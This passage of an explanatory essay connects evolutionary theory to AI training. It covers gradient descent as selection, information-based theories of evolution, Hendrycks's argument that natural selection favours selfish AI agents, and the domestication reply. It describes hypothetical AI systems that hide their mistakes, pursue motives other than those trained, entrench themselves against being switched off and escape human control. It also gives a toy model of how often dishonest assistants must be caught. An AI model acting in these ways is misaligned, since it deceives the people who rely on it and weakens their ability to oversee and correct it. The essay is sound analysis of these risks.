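Gradient descent may be more like selection than it seems, even though it adjusts one set of weights and has no rivals to eliminate. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) compared it with a simple form of evolution that also uses only one network. A program adds a small random number to each weight. It draws each number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, so increases and decreases are equally likely. The program keeps the mutated network if the loss has not risen, and otherwise returns to the old one.

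The result follows from a short calculation. If mutations are tiny, the loss behaves like a smooth slope, and half of all mutations go downhill. Along the steepest direction, the average size of a mutation is *σ*√(2/π), or about 0.8*σ*. In every other direction, the accepted mutations cancel out on average. As half the attempts fail, the average movement per attempt is:

½ × *σ*√(2/π) = *σ*/√(2π) ≈ 0.4*σ*

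This movement is straight downhill, which is where gradient descent would go. The size of the step doesn't depend on how steep the slope is, as it does in ordinary gradient descent, but a more lenient rule restores that dependence. Suppose the program sometimes accepts a mutation that raises the loss by Δ*L*, with probability *e*^(−*β*Δ*L*), where a larger *β* means stricter selection. The average change per attempt is then:

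Δ*w* = −(*βσ*²/2)∇*L*

This is the rule for gradient descent, with *βσ*²/2 as the step size *η*. To test the theory, Whitelam and colleagues used the strict rule to train a network with 7,489 weights to reproduce a sine curve. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, but their average gave nearly the same network as gradient descent did.

The match is exact only as mutations shrink towards zero. The loss must also be a fixed function of the weights, and the match holds for the average of many runs, since each run includes random noise. With larger mutations, the network can still learn but may follow a different path. The proof doesn't cover populations whose members exchange parts, or mutations that change a network's design.

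In the mutation procedure, the program compares a parent with its mutant and keeps one, which is selection in a minimal sense. Gradient descent gets the same average result without creating variants to compare. The program calculates the direction in which selection would have moved the weights and moves them that way directly.

Frank starts from the Price equation. Its selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), always equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best relates fitness to the trait. In the earlier example of three lines of AI models, the variance in agreeableness was 0.06 and relative fitness rose by 1.67 for each unit of agreeableness. Multiplying them gives 0.10, the same selection term as before. Frank writes the general version, for any number of traits, as:

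Δ*θ̄* = **Mf** + **b** + *ξ*

Here *θ̄* is the list of average trait values. The "force", **f**, contains the slopes of fitness, and the "metric", **M**, contains the variances and covariances of the traits. The "bias", **b**, corresponds to the transmission term, and *ξ* is random noise.

To derive gradient descent, Frank imagines that the members of the population become more and more alike, so that the slope fitted through them approaches the gradient at a single point. But their variance also approaches zero, and in a real population selection would then stop. Frank therefore replaces the variance in the metric **M** with the step size, which developers choose, and the formula becomes Δ*θ* = *η***f**. The step size doesn't run out, unlike the differences among animals that **M** measures in a flock of sheep, which strong selection uses up.

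The formula also covers Newton's method, a standard way to find a function's best value, and Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities using evidence. If fitting the formula made gradient descent a kind of natural selection, Newton's method would be one too. Frank does not present his law as an empirical hypothesis, and it is useful mainly because it lets people apply methods from one field in another. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, also borrow across fields, using theories of learning in neural networks to study how evolution might improve a population's ability to evolve.

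Gradient descent on one model is not natural selection by Godfrey-Smith's definition, which requires inherited differences that cause different rates of reproduction. Selection can still occur among several agents that each learn by gradient descent. Frank describes methods in which the program occasionally replaces a weak agent with a copy of a strong one. Here the learning belongs in the Price equation's transmission term and the replacement in its selection term. Developers do much the same by hand when they abandon weak training runs and build on the best one.

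### From human evolution to trained AI

Some people use human evolution to predict what training will do to an AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that developers who train an AI towards one goal will probably get a system that pursues something else. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped them when calories were scarce. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies no energy. People turned out to want sweetness itself, though selection had favoured that preference only because sweet foods supplied calories. This was hard to see until people had the technology to separate sweetness from calories.

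Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to have a similar result. Gradient descent changes weights according to how a model behaves, so it can produce any motive that leads to good behaviour during training. A more capable AI would have new options, including its own equivalents of sucralose, and its developers would only then discover what it had been pursuing.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope had already objected to earlier versions of this argument in two 2023 essays, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*. He thinks the argument compares the wrong processes. Evolution acts on genes, which build a brain that learns and give it some basic rewards. A person's particular values then develop through learning. Gradient descent acts directly on the weights that produce an AI's behaviour, so Pope regards learning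 within a lifetime as its closest human counterpart. In his account, people learn to want ice cream because they have found eating it rewarding. If he is right, developers should take care over which behaviour they reward.

Hinton and Nowlan's model illustrates the difference. Selection in the model could change only an organism's starting point, and offspring did not inherit what the organism learned. Whitelam and colleagues' result doesn't remove this difference, because the mutations in their work alter a network's weights directly, whereas human mutations alter genes, which affect what a brain learns only indirectly.

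Pope also criticises the idea of a "sharp left turn", Soares's term for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities in which its good behaviour fails to carry over. Human abilities grew very quickly once culture took off, while human genes changed little. Pope attributes this to how much learning had previously been lost. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned was lost at its death, and culture made it possible to keep much more. AI training already preserves what a model learns, so he sees no comparable gain left to cause a sudden jump. This removes one reason to expect a jump, but others remain, such as AI systems becoming able to do their own research.

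Defenders of the analogy can accept that lifetime learning is the better comparison and still keep their main point. A child whose parents praise her for a tidy room may come to value tidiness, praise, or hiding her mess in a cupboard, and her parents see the same tidy room in each case. Ofria's programs are a simpler example because they behaved differently under test without having learned anything during their lifetimes.

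But this reply shows only that good behaviour in training is compatible with unwanted motives, which is weaker than showing that such motives are likely. Children's upbringing provides many cases, with mixed results, while the evolution of human motives is a single case in which nobody was trying to produce any particular motive. Belyaev, in contrast, deliberately selected foxes for calm behaviour towards people, and the foxes he bred were calm.

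The human case may also be a poor guide because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have wanted to maximise it. This obstacle to wanting what selection favours is much smaller for a language model trained on human writing, which has plenty of information about what its developers want. That doesn't guarantee good motives, since a model can understand a goal without having it.

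## Theories that define evolution by information, 2003 to 2025

Frank's formula for learning algorithms also covers Bayesian updating, which, unlike gradient descent, has the same form as selection without any adjustment. Several researchers have tried to define evolution by what happens to information, which would let evolutionary theory cover AI without any dispute over genes, offspring or breeders. The risk is that such a definition fits AI whatever AI does, so it matters whether each theory makes a claim about AI that could be false, and whether it explains why a trait spread or only redescribes the change.

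### Selection and Bayes's rule

Suppose two variants of a program each make up half of a population. Every copy of the first leaves three descendants and every copy of the second leaves one, so the average is two. Biologists calculate the new shares with the replicator equation:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

The first variant rises to 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the second falls to 0.5 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.25.

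Now suppose a woman has a bag of marbles that could be one of two kinds. In the first kind 60% of the marbles are red, and in the second 20%. She thinks the two kinds equally likely, and then draws a red marble. Bayes's rule gives her new probability for each kind:

new probability = old probability × chance of red in that kind ÷ average chance of red

The average chance of red is 0.4, so the probability of the first kind rises to 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75.

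Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term. Variants correspond to hypotheses, their shares of the population to probabilities, and their fitness to how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. Shalizi (2009) found the same correspondence independently in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. The replicator equation is slightly more general, because a variant's fitness can depend on how common the other variants are, whereas how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence doesn't depend on how probable the other hypotheses are.

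Both equations only redistribute what is already there. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, point out that a variant with a share of zero stays at zero, like the better fish hook in the village where nobody used it. Similarly, a person who gives a hypothesis zero probability can't learn that it is true. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) extends the comparison to an equation that includes mutation. That equation still requires a list of possible types, which can't include a new AI design before someone thinks of it.

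Selection also needs an environment that is fairly consistent in the long run. If users favour the first program by three to one this year and the second by three to one next year, the shares go from a half each to 0.75 and 0.25, then back to a half each. Shalizi allows the environment to fluctuate, but his results assume that each type's average performance settles to a definite value over time.

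The mathematics doesn't depend on biology. Harper concludes that results such as Fisher's theorem are mathematical facts that happen to describe evolution. No evidence about AI models could therefore disprove the match with Bayes's rule. The match also can't explain the models' traits, because someone has to supply the fitness values first. Nor does it mean that selection in a population of AI models gives the population accurate information about anything except which models people copy.

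### How selection stores information

To say how much a population has learned, these researchers use relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a distribution *p* and a reference distribution *q*, it is:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

For each possibility *i*, one divides its probability in *p* by its probability in *q* and takes the logarithm, then averages the results, weighting each by its probability in *p*. With base-2 logarithms, the answer is in bits. In Baez and Pollard's example, someone who thinks a coin is fair and then hears that it landed heads gains one bit, while someone already certain of heads gains nothing.

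For the two programs, the first generation of selection gives 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. The table continues the example. Its last column gives the distance from the current shares to the final state, in which only the first program remains. Baez and Pollard interpret this distance as the information the population has "left to learn".

| Generation | Share of first program | Bits gained since the start | Bits left to learn |
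|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

After the start, the last two columns add up to less than 1 because relative entropy doesn't behave like ordinary distance. The relative entropies of two successive stages can add up to less than the relative entropy between the first shares and the last.

In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, Frank (2012) argues that biologists should always have written their equations in these terms instead of using variances. He shows that when selection changes the shares, the rise in average log fitness equals the relative entropy of the new shares to the old plus that of the old shares to the new. In the first generation of the example, the average of log₂ fitness rises by 0.40, from 0.79 to 1.19. The two relative entropies are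 0.19 and 0.21, which also add up to 0.40.

In this sense a population stores information about its environment. Someone who knew that dark moths survive better on sooty bark could estimate from the moths in a trap how dirty the local trees had been. But Frank separates the amount of information from its meaning. The same 0.19-bit shift could be a response to soot, to price or to users' preference for flattery. Other evolutionary forces erode the information that selection has stored, and when a population stops changing, the gains and losses are equal.

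Learning of this kind can also stall. According to Baez and Pollard, the amount left to learn never rises if the final mix does at least as well against any current population as that population does against itself, but it may not fall either. Suppose three programs each take users from one rival and lose them to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the simplest model, their shares cycle for ever and the amount left to learn stays the same. The same could happen to AI models whose success depends mainly on which rivals are popular.

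A small population can also drift from equal shares to 75% and 25% by chance, and the formula still gives 0.19 bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, avoid this problem by comparing the range of outcomes that selection would produce with the range that would occur without it. If selection settles which of the four DNA letters appears at each of *n* positions, it stores 2*n* bits. Letters that selection does not settle would probably come out differently if evolution ran again under the same conditions. The human genome has about three billion letters, so it could hold about six billion bits, but Hledík and colleagues think it probably contains far less. They also prove a limit on how much information selection can add in one generation. The limit depends on the population's size and how much its members differ in fitness.

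A similar limit applies when developers choose among finished models, for the same reason that bankruptcies supply so few bits in Yudkowsky's argument about firms. If developers train ten versions and keep one, their choice supplies at most log₂10, or about 3.3 bits. That choice could explain a trait that one version in ten would have had anyway. If only one in a million would have had it, the training or the design almost certainly explains it. Besides describing a change, information theory can therefore rule out selection as the explanation, provided that someone knows how common the trait was among the candidates.

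### Functional information

Functional information is a measure of how rare it is for something to work. The biologist Jack Szostak introduced it in 2003 for molecules such as RNA, and Robert Hazen and colleagues extended it to other systems in 2007, as *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) recounts. Let *F* be the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as required. Then:

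*I* = −log₂(*F*)

If every configuration works well enough, *F* is 1 and *I* is 0. If one in a million works, *I* is about 20 bits. *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026) cites values of roughly 30 to 80 bits for aptamers, which are RNA molecules that bind to particular targets.

Functional information can be calculated exactly for the delivery van in the account of genetic algorithms. Its six parcels can be combined into 64 different loads. Two of them earn £18, the most any permissible load can earn, so the functional information for £18 is −log₂(2/64) = 5 bits. Five loads earn at least £17, so the functional information for £17 is about 3.7 bits.

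These figures depend on the van as well as the load. In a van strong enough to carry everything, 34 of the 64 loads earn at least £18, and the functional information for that target falls to 0.9 bits, although the winning loads have not changed. Similarly, *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) reports that the functional information in HIV's protease, an enzyme the virus needs, falls when patients receive antiviral drugs and rises again as the virus evolves resistance.

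Listing 64 loads is easy, but most real systems have far too many configurations to list. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* limits its calculation to 160 simulated strands that had results available. For an AI model, the configurations might be all possible settings of its weights, and the function might be passing a test. Nobody can count the settings that pass, and a random sample would almost certainly contain none.

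### The proposed law

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new law of nature. The law predicts that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for some function.

Wong and colleagues apply the law beyond living things. The first stars consisted mostly of hydrogen and helium, and the life and death of stars produced more than 100 elements. About 20 kinds of mineral formed first, and Earth now has more than 5,900. In each case many parts can combine in many ways, and some combinations last longer than others. Wong and colleagues count this persistence as a kind of selection. They also describe selection for processes that keep themselves going, as a star does, and selection for the ability to generate new functions. They expect their measure to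 work for languages, scientific knowledge and computer code too.

This idea of selection is much looser than Lewontin's because it does not require heredity. A mineral that survives for a billion years counts as selected for persistence, even though it leaves no offspring that resemble it. An AI model that stays on a company's servers because nobody deleted it would count too. Dropping heredity lets the law cover both stars and software, but heredity is what allows selection among moths or models to build on its earlier results.

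Part of the law follows from the definition. Wong and colleagues explain that selection alone doesn't raise functional information over time, and that either the required level of function must rise or the range of possible configurations must expand. Raising the required level can never increase the fraction of configurations that meets it, and normally reduces that fraction, which by definition raises functional information. Expanding the range can also raise functional information without any improvement in function. If the driver is offered a seventh parcel that weighs 20 kg, the number of possible loads doubles to 128 but still only two earn £18, so the functional information rises from 5 bits to 6.

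The choice of function causes a similar difficulty. Wong and colleagues reply that a function and its setting can be specified objectively, so the measure depends on context without being subjective. That is right once someone has chosen the function. But if a company retrains its models to be more accurate and less agreeable, their functional information may rise for accuracy and fall for agreeableness. The law requires a function that is under selection, and identifying that function takes the same evidence as any other claim about selection.

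Sometimes people supply the function themselves. In Wong's example, reported by Carnegie Science, bartenders have tried many cocktail recipes over the years and kept the ones that taste good. On his account, the functional information of drink recipes has increased. The example suits AI well, since developers also try many versions and keep those that people like. It also shows how little the law adds, because anyone who knows what drinkers enjoy can already explain which recipes bartenders kept.

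In a letter, Root-Bernstein objected to the phrase "selection for", to the neglect of simple organisms, and to what she saw as a human-centred view. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that their law, like gravity, needs no agent with a goal. They added that atoms and minerals may reach a limit of complexity, and that bacteria are less simple than they look because most live in cooperating communities. They also denied ranking humans above other species. These answers make the law more plausible but harder to refute, because it can be consistent with complexity that stays low, grows or levels off.

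The original proposal includes a possible test on Titan, a moon of Saturn with no known life. Acetylene there might form graphene, sheets of carbon that can hold hydrogen, and the hydrogen might help replace methane that sunlight destroys. This would keep the moon's organic chemistry going. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission could look for the graphene. Finding it would support this account of Titan's chemistry, but not finding it would hardly refute the law, since selection on Titan might be too weak.

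No comparable test exists for AI. The law implies that models will become better at whatever selection favours, which few people doubt, but it doesn't specify whether that will be accuracy, low cost or flattery. Nor is it clear that the law applies to gradient descent, which doesn't work by eliminating competing variants. If it does, a rise in functional information can't show whether selection or training was responsible; otherwise, the law leaves out much of how AI models acquire their abilities.

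### Pan-Evo

The Australian biologist William Sherwin treats information itself as what evolves. *Pan-Evo* (Sherwin, 2024) defines information as order that could carry meaning for a suitable recipient, even if nobody has identified the recipient yet. In his example, scrambling the letters of "hello how are you" leaves their entropy the same, but only the original order means anything to an English speaker.

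Sherwin argues that information inside and outside biology changes through innovation, transmission, adaptation and movement. In one of his examples, radiation turns a chemical that speeds up its own formation into a new one that multiplies faster and displaces the original. AI fits this account because people and programs alter code, computers copy it, tests remove poor versions, and machines or signals carry it from place to place.

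He describes AI training as a rapid cycle of trial, error and replication, and groups neural networks with programs that try random changes. This description fits genetic algorithms well, but most neural networks learn by gradient descent, so a model can gain a lot of information during training without copying or selection.

Sherwin proposes that two things belong to the same "panspecies" if they influence each other more by exchanging information than by competing, cooperating or preying on each other. He suggests that a split, or "panspeciation", may be starting between information in machines and information in human minds, and that it would grow as machines took over their own design and production. Humans need water and oxygen, which damage machines, while machines can tolerate places such as the Moon and Mars. He argues that AI, if truly intelligent, may therefore prefer to live elsewhere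 and would compete little with people.

This prediction, at least, could be false, since AI might stay on Earth and compete with people for land and electricity. But Sherwin bases it on the physical needs of machines and an assumption about what an intelligent AI would want, not on his four processes, which are equally compatible with fierce competition. The separation is also incomplete by his own definition, because language models learn from human writing and people read what the models write.

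Sherwin also predicts that if AI takes over more mental tasks, selection might begin to work against parts of the human brain that use a lot of energy, although he notes that any large change could take thousands of generations. He warns that two equations of similar form need not describe the same thing. His theory is more useful for finding comparisons between biology and computing than for explaining why any particular AI trait spread.

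### Assembly theory and multilevel learning

In 2023, the chemist Lee Cronin and colleagues, including Abhishek Sharma and Dániel Czégel, presented assembly theory as a theory of selection and evolution. They look for traces of selection in objects themselves. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of steps needed to build it when finished pieces can be reused. Joining letters to make "banana" takes four steps, which produce "na", "nana", "ba" and "banana". A six-letter word with no repeated letters takes five. The researchers combine this index with the number of copies, reasoning that chance might make one complicated object but is unlikely to make thousands of identical ones.

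Sherwin reports that researchers have not widely accepted an earlier proposal to tell living from non-living things in this way. He also notes that two very different objects can have the same index, so a useful comparison must record which steps they share. A comment on the blog The Egg and the Rock quotes the science writer Philip Ball, who reported that evolutionary biologists had denounced the 2023 paper as nonsense and even as "a Trojan horse for creationism".

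Thousands of identical copies of a large file of model weights would presumably count as strong evidence of selection, but poor evidence of what did the selecting, because the file looks the same whether its developers distributed the copies or the model spread by itself. The index also doesn't distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one of the same complexity.

In 2022 Vitaly Vanchurin, Eugene Koonin and colleagues proposed a theory of evolution as learning on several levels, in which natural selection follows from the reduction of a loss function. Watson and colleagues had earlier applied learning theory to the narrower question of whether evolution can prepare a population for an environment it has never met, which selection is usually thought unable to do. A learning system can do well on new examples if they share a pattern with the old ones. Evolution changes how organisms develop,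 and so changes which variants can arise later. Watson and colleagues suggest that evolved patterns of development might help populations in new environments in a similar way.

If all evolution is learning, it must reduce some loss, and that loss is hard to identify. Developers specify a loss before they train a model, but nobody specified one for the evolution of moths. If a theorist can choose the loss after seeing which variants survived, almost any change will look like learning. Even for AI, learning at one level may conflict with learning at another. Training might lower a model's error in predicting text while users spread the models that flatter them most. A theory of multilevel learning would be falsifiable if it specified which loss the market as a whole would reduce before anyone counted the copies of each model.

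## The argument that natural selection will shape AI, and the reply from domestication, 2023 and 2024

Information theory can measure how far selection has changed a population, but it doesn't identify which traits selection favours. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, tried to identify them for AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that the most influential AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. In a 2024 reply, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets the usual conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows, because people still do most of the selecting.

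### Variation, retention and fitness in AI

Hendrycks thinks that if future AI agents meet the Lewontin conditions, one can predict some of their traits without knowing how they will work. He points out that astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity.

He expects variation because individuals will fine-tune assistants for their own needs, armies will want agents for defence, and companies will want agents that make money. Different AI systems working together also tend to make more accurate predictions than one alone. He therefore thinks a population of agents is more likely than a single all-powerful one.

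He calls heredity "retention", and requires only that each version resemble the one before it. Developers can customise an existing agent, agents can design similar agents, and a new agent can imitate an old one's behaviour. No parent has to copy itself. Ideas spread in the same way, without chromosomes. Alchemists taught their ideas to pupils, and some of those ideas developed into modern chemistry.

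Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which he says requires similarity but not reproduction. The equation actually holds even if descendants are nothing like their parents, but then the effects of selection are not passed on to the next generation. Hendrycks adds that fast development is no obstacle, because successive versions can resemble each other even if the whole population changes radically within a year. That is enough for selection to occur, but whether its effects accumulate depends on how much resemblance remains after many rounds of redesign. Yudkowsky raised the same doubt about firms.

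Differences in fitness are the easiest condition to meet, since people already copy some AI systems far more than others. Accuracy and low cost can help a system spread, but so can harmful traits. Hendrycks imagines one AI that is easy to switch off and another that a company has built into its daily operations. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second has a better chance of lasting and spreading, even if nobody designed it to resist being switched off.

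Many things meet these conditions. Hendrycks lists political parties, musical genres and car designs among them, but he doesn't think they all threaten humanity. Car designs aren't agents, and political parties can't exist without people. His forecast of danger therefore also assumes that AI systems will act as agents and will eventually be able to do without people.

### How competition could weaken human control

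The first premise, that natural selection may come to dominate, rests on a story about competition between companies. Companies begin by giving AI agents small tasks such as writing emails. After the agents have gone months or years without a serious mistake, the companies stop checking their work to save time. Later they give the agents vague goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Any company that refuses falls behind its rivals. Hendrycks (2023) made the same forecast for general readers in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, writing that AI systems will gain more control over society's key decisions as they become more autonomous.

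Competition also affects the rules that agents follow. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when this looks safe and profitable. Hendrycks expects such agents to outperform the others, even if they rarely break the law.

People may even accept a danger they can see. In another of his examples, a government at war estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its AI weapons if it gives them more autonomy. If it holds back while the enemy goes ahead, it is certain to lose the war. The government might take the risk even though it doesn't want dangerous weapons.

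As evidence that this has already begun, Hendrycks describes how AI has become harder to understand. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became a much stronger player, but its decisions are harder to explain. Language models later acquired abilities their developers had not planned. This history supports his claim that developers will trade transparency for performance. It is not evidence of selection for selfishness, because AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but has no more tendency to protect itself.

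### Why animals cooperate, and why AI might not

Hendrycks supports his second premise with evidence from animals. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made males care for every cub would soon become rare, since its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

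Hendrycks considers whether the causes of cooperation in animals and humans would also make AI agents help people. He expects these causes to stop working once AI is much more capable than any human.

| Cause of cooperation | How it works | Why it may fail between AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Helpers receive favours in return, directly or through a good reputation | People would have little to offer |
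| Kin selection | Animals help relatives, which carry many of the same genes | AI agents resemble one another far more than they resemble people |
| Group selection | Cooperative groups do better than quarrelsome ones | Groups of AI agents alone would do better than mixed groups |
| Morality and reason | Intelligent beings work out how they ought to behave | Moral truths may not exist, may not favour people, or may not motivate AI |

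Kin selection has a simple formula, which the British biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping relatives spreads if:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Full sisters have an *r* of ½, so selection favors helping a sister if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. Two copies of the same AI model would have an *r* of 1, so selection would favor their helping each other whenever *b* exceeded *c*. Between an AI and a person *r* is about 0, so no *b* is large enough for selection to favor helping. Hendrycks misstates the inequality, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. In lecture slides on the argument, he accordingly defines selfishness as egoism plus nepotism.

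Breeders made most dogs gentle with people by choosing which dogs had puppies. None of the causes in the table fully explains this gentleness, since dogs and people are not close kin and dogs do not become kind through reasoning. Hendrycks discusses ways for people to steer AI, including better training objectives, artificial consciences and regulation, but he leaves the distinction between natural and artificial selection to an appendix.

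### The reason for setting artificial selection aside

In that appendix, Hendrycks argues that the people who choose AI systems are less free than they appear. A developer who wants to stay in business has to pick the systems that sell, even if she would prefer safer ones. He concludes that when people select an AI to make it more competitive, one can just as well call this natural selection, and that nearly all industrial AI development involves this kind of selection. He also cites Godfrey-Smith, who gives the distinction between natural and artificial selection little weight in biology.

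He adds two practical limits. First, if one developer breeds selfishness out of its agents and they become less competitive, others can still build selfish ones. Second, people may notice a problem only after they depend on a system, when replacing it could be as hard as rebuilding the internet from scratch to make it secure.

Competition constrains breeders but doesn't determine what they breed. Because their customers paid for eggs, competing commercial poultry breeders got hens that pecked each other to death. Lapdog breeders also compete, but by producing dogs that are pleasant to have around. Even if developers have to follow the market, the outcome depends on whether the market rewards selfish AI.

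The appendix also adopts Godfrey-Smith's stricter recipe, which rules out a directional bias in inheritance. Developers who retrain every successor to be less deceptive introduce such a bias. Deception could then become rarer even if deceptive agents left more descendants, just as agreeableness became rarer among the three lines of AI models.

### A request for a formal model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that such an extreme conclusion rested on words alone. In his Marginal Revolution post on the paper, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked for a model of the kind that biologists and economists routinely build. He wanted the model to assume that people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. It should also assume that people can use contracts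 that reward an AI for good work, as employers do with staff, and can stop investing in systems that shirk.

A very small model, with invented numbers, shows what the two sides would have to measure. Suppose each honest assistant leaves one copy a year. A dishonest assistant hides its mistakes, so it looks better and leaves 1 + *b* copies, unless someone catches it and its operator deletes it. If *d* is the chance of being caught, a dishonest assistant leaves (1 − *d*)(1 + *b*) copies on average. Dishonesty becomes more common if this is greater than 1, which is the same as:

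*d* < *b*/(1 + *b*)

If dishonest assistants are copied 10% more than honest ones, catching just over 9% of them each year is enough to stop dishonesty from spreading. If they are copied 50% more, inspectors have to catch more than a third. Hendrycks expects the reward for bad behaviour to be high and detection to be poor, but he estimates neither. Cowen's first assumption doesn't settle the matter either, because a dishonest assistant also pleases its users until they find out.

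The model leaves out retraining, which could turn a dishonest assistant into an honest one without deleting it. It also treats all buyers alike. But it does show that checking the Lewontin conditions can't settle the dispute, because they hold whichever side of the inequality is larger.

### AI's place in a Darwinian space

Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian. They argue that AI meets the minimum conditions for a Darwinian population but differs from the clearest biological cases in several ways.

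| Dimension | Clearest biological cases | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Possibly copying errors, but also deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs from scratch |
| Borrowing across lines | Little or none | Common, especially when companies publish their models |
| Direction by agents | None | Engineers partly foresee the effects of changes and choose what to keep |

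If every company borrows a useful technique within a month, the technique gives the inventor's line of models almost no lasting advantage. But borrowing can also spread bad traits. Hendrycks gives the example of TikTok's addictive short videos, which spread when other companies copied them, even though the copying mixed the lines of descent.

Large steps and deliberate changes also limit what selection can explain, but they don't make AI safe. An engineer who redesigns an agent from scratch can introduce a dangerous trait in one step. Boudry and Friederich therefore base most of their argument on the last row of the table, especially on who chooses which systems to keep.

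### Two meanings of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He shows that AI will undergo natural selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but his evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which are products of blind selection. They say it doesn't matter whether breeding is called natural selection, as long as one doesn't predict the traits of a bred population from those of wild ones.

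Dogs are the counterexample in the domestication reply. They vary in aggression, puppies inherit some of it, and people often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Dogs therefore meet all three Lewontin conditions, yet many breeds are meek. Wallace warned in 1858 against drawing conclusions about wild animals from domestic ones, and the objection here is to doing the reverse.

"Selfish" changes its meaning in a similar way. Under Hendrycks's definition, even an AI that puts people out of work without knowing what a person is can be selfish. It is hardly surprising if successful AI systems are selfish in that sense, because the definition refers to spreading. Boudry and Friederich observe that one could also say a cocker spaniel's genes cleverly manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. This adds nothing to the explanation that people like floppy ears. The worrying claim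 is about agents that treat their own survival as a goal whatever their designers want, and it needs separate evidence.

The charge is fair to the main text of Hendrycks's paper, but less so to the appendix. There he gives a reason for moving from one meaning to the other: competition forces people to choose what an unguided process would have chosen. Boudry and Friederich have to show that this is wrong. The example of dogs isn't enough, because dog owners rarely face competitive pressure to choose less gentle dogs.

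### Domesticated AI

They propose regarding AI as domesticated. Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich judged in 2024 that people fully controlled AI's reproduction, because people decided which systems to develop, release and discard. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, was not producing its successor by making varied copies of itself and letting them compete. Even when developers used a genetic algorithm, they decided when to start and stop it.

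In a 2025 summary of the argument, Boudry adds that companies hurry to correct chatbots that encourage suicide or urge a journalist to leave his wife. This is good evidence of what companies want, but retraining a model to remove a fault belongs in the Price equation's transmission term, not its selection term. Retraining may be better for safety than selection, since developers can correct a fault without finding a rival model that lacks it.

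Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed AI systems for lethality, which would count as domesticated as long as the army controlled their reproduction. People have bred fighting dogs, which sometimes attack their owners. The outcome depends on what the breeder wants, and Boudry and Friederich give no assurance that every AI breeder will want something harmless.

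Breeders don't always get the traits they want. Boudry notes that cattle still kick and struggle when in danger, after thousands of years of domestication. He contrasts them with an animal in one of Douglas Adams's comic novels that wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to diners. He suggests that developers should similarly aim for an AI that doesn't resist being switched off at all. This may be easier than breeding such cattle, because cattle inherited their fear from wild ancestors and AI models have no such ancestors.

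### When the breeder is a market

A dog breeder can decide alone which puppies to keep, but the spread of AI systems depends on what developers release, what customers buy and what governments restrict. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that such a market can produce results that no one in it intended. But they argue that ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless products, because companies compete to supply whatever the market rewards.

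Boudry and Friederich's first example is aviation, where airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. An airline with a bad safety record can lose passengers. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also credit better engineering and regulation for the improvement in safety.

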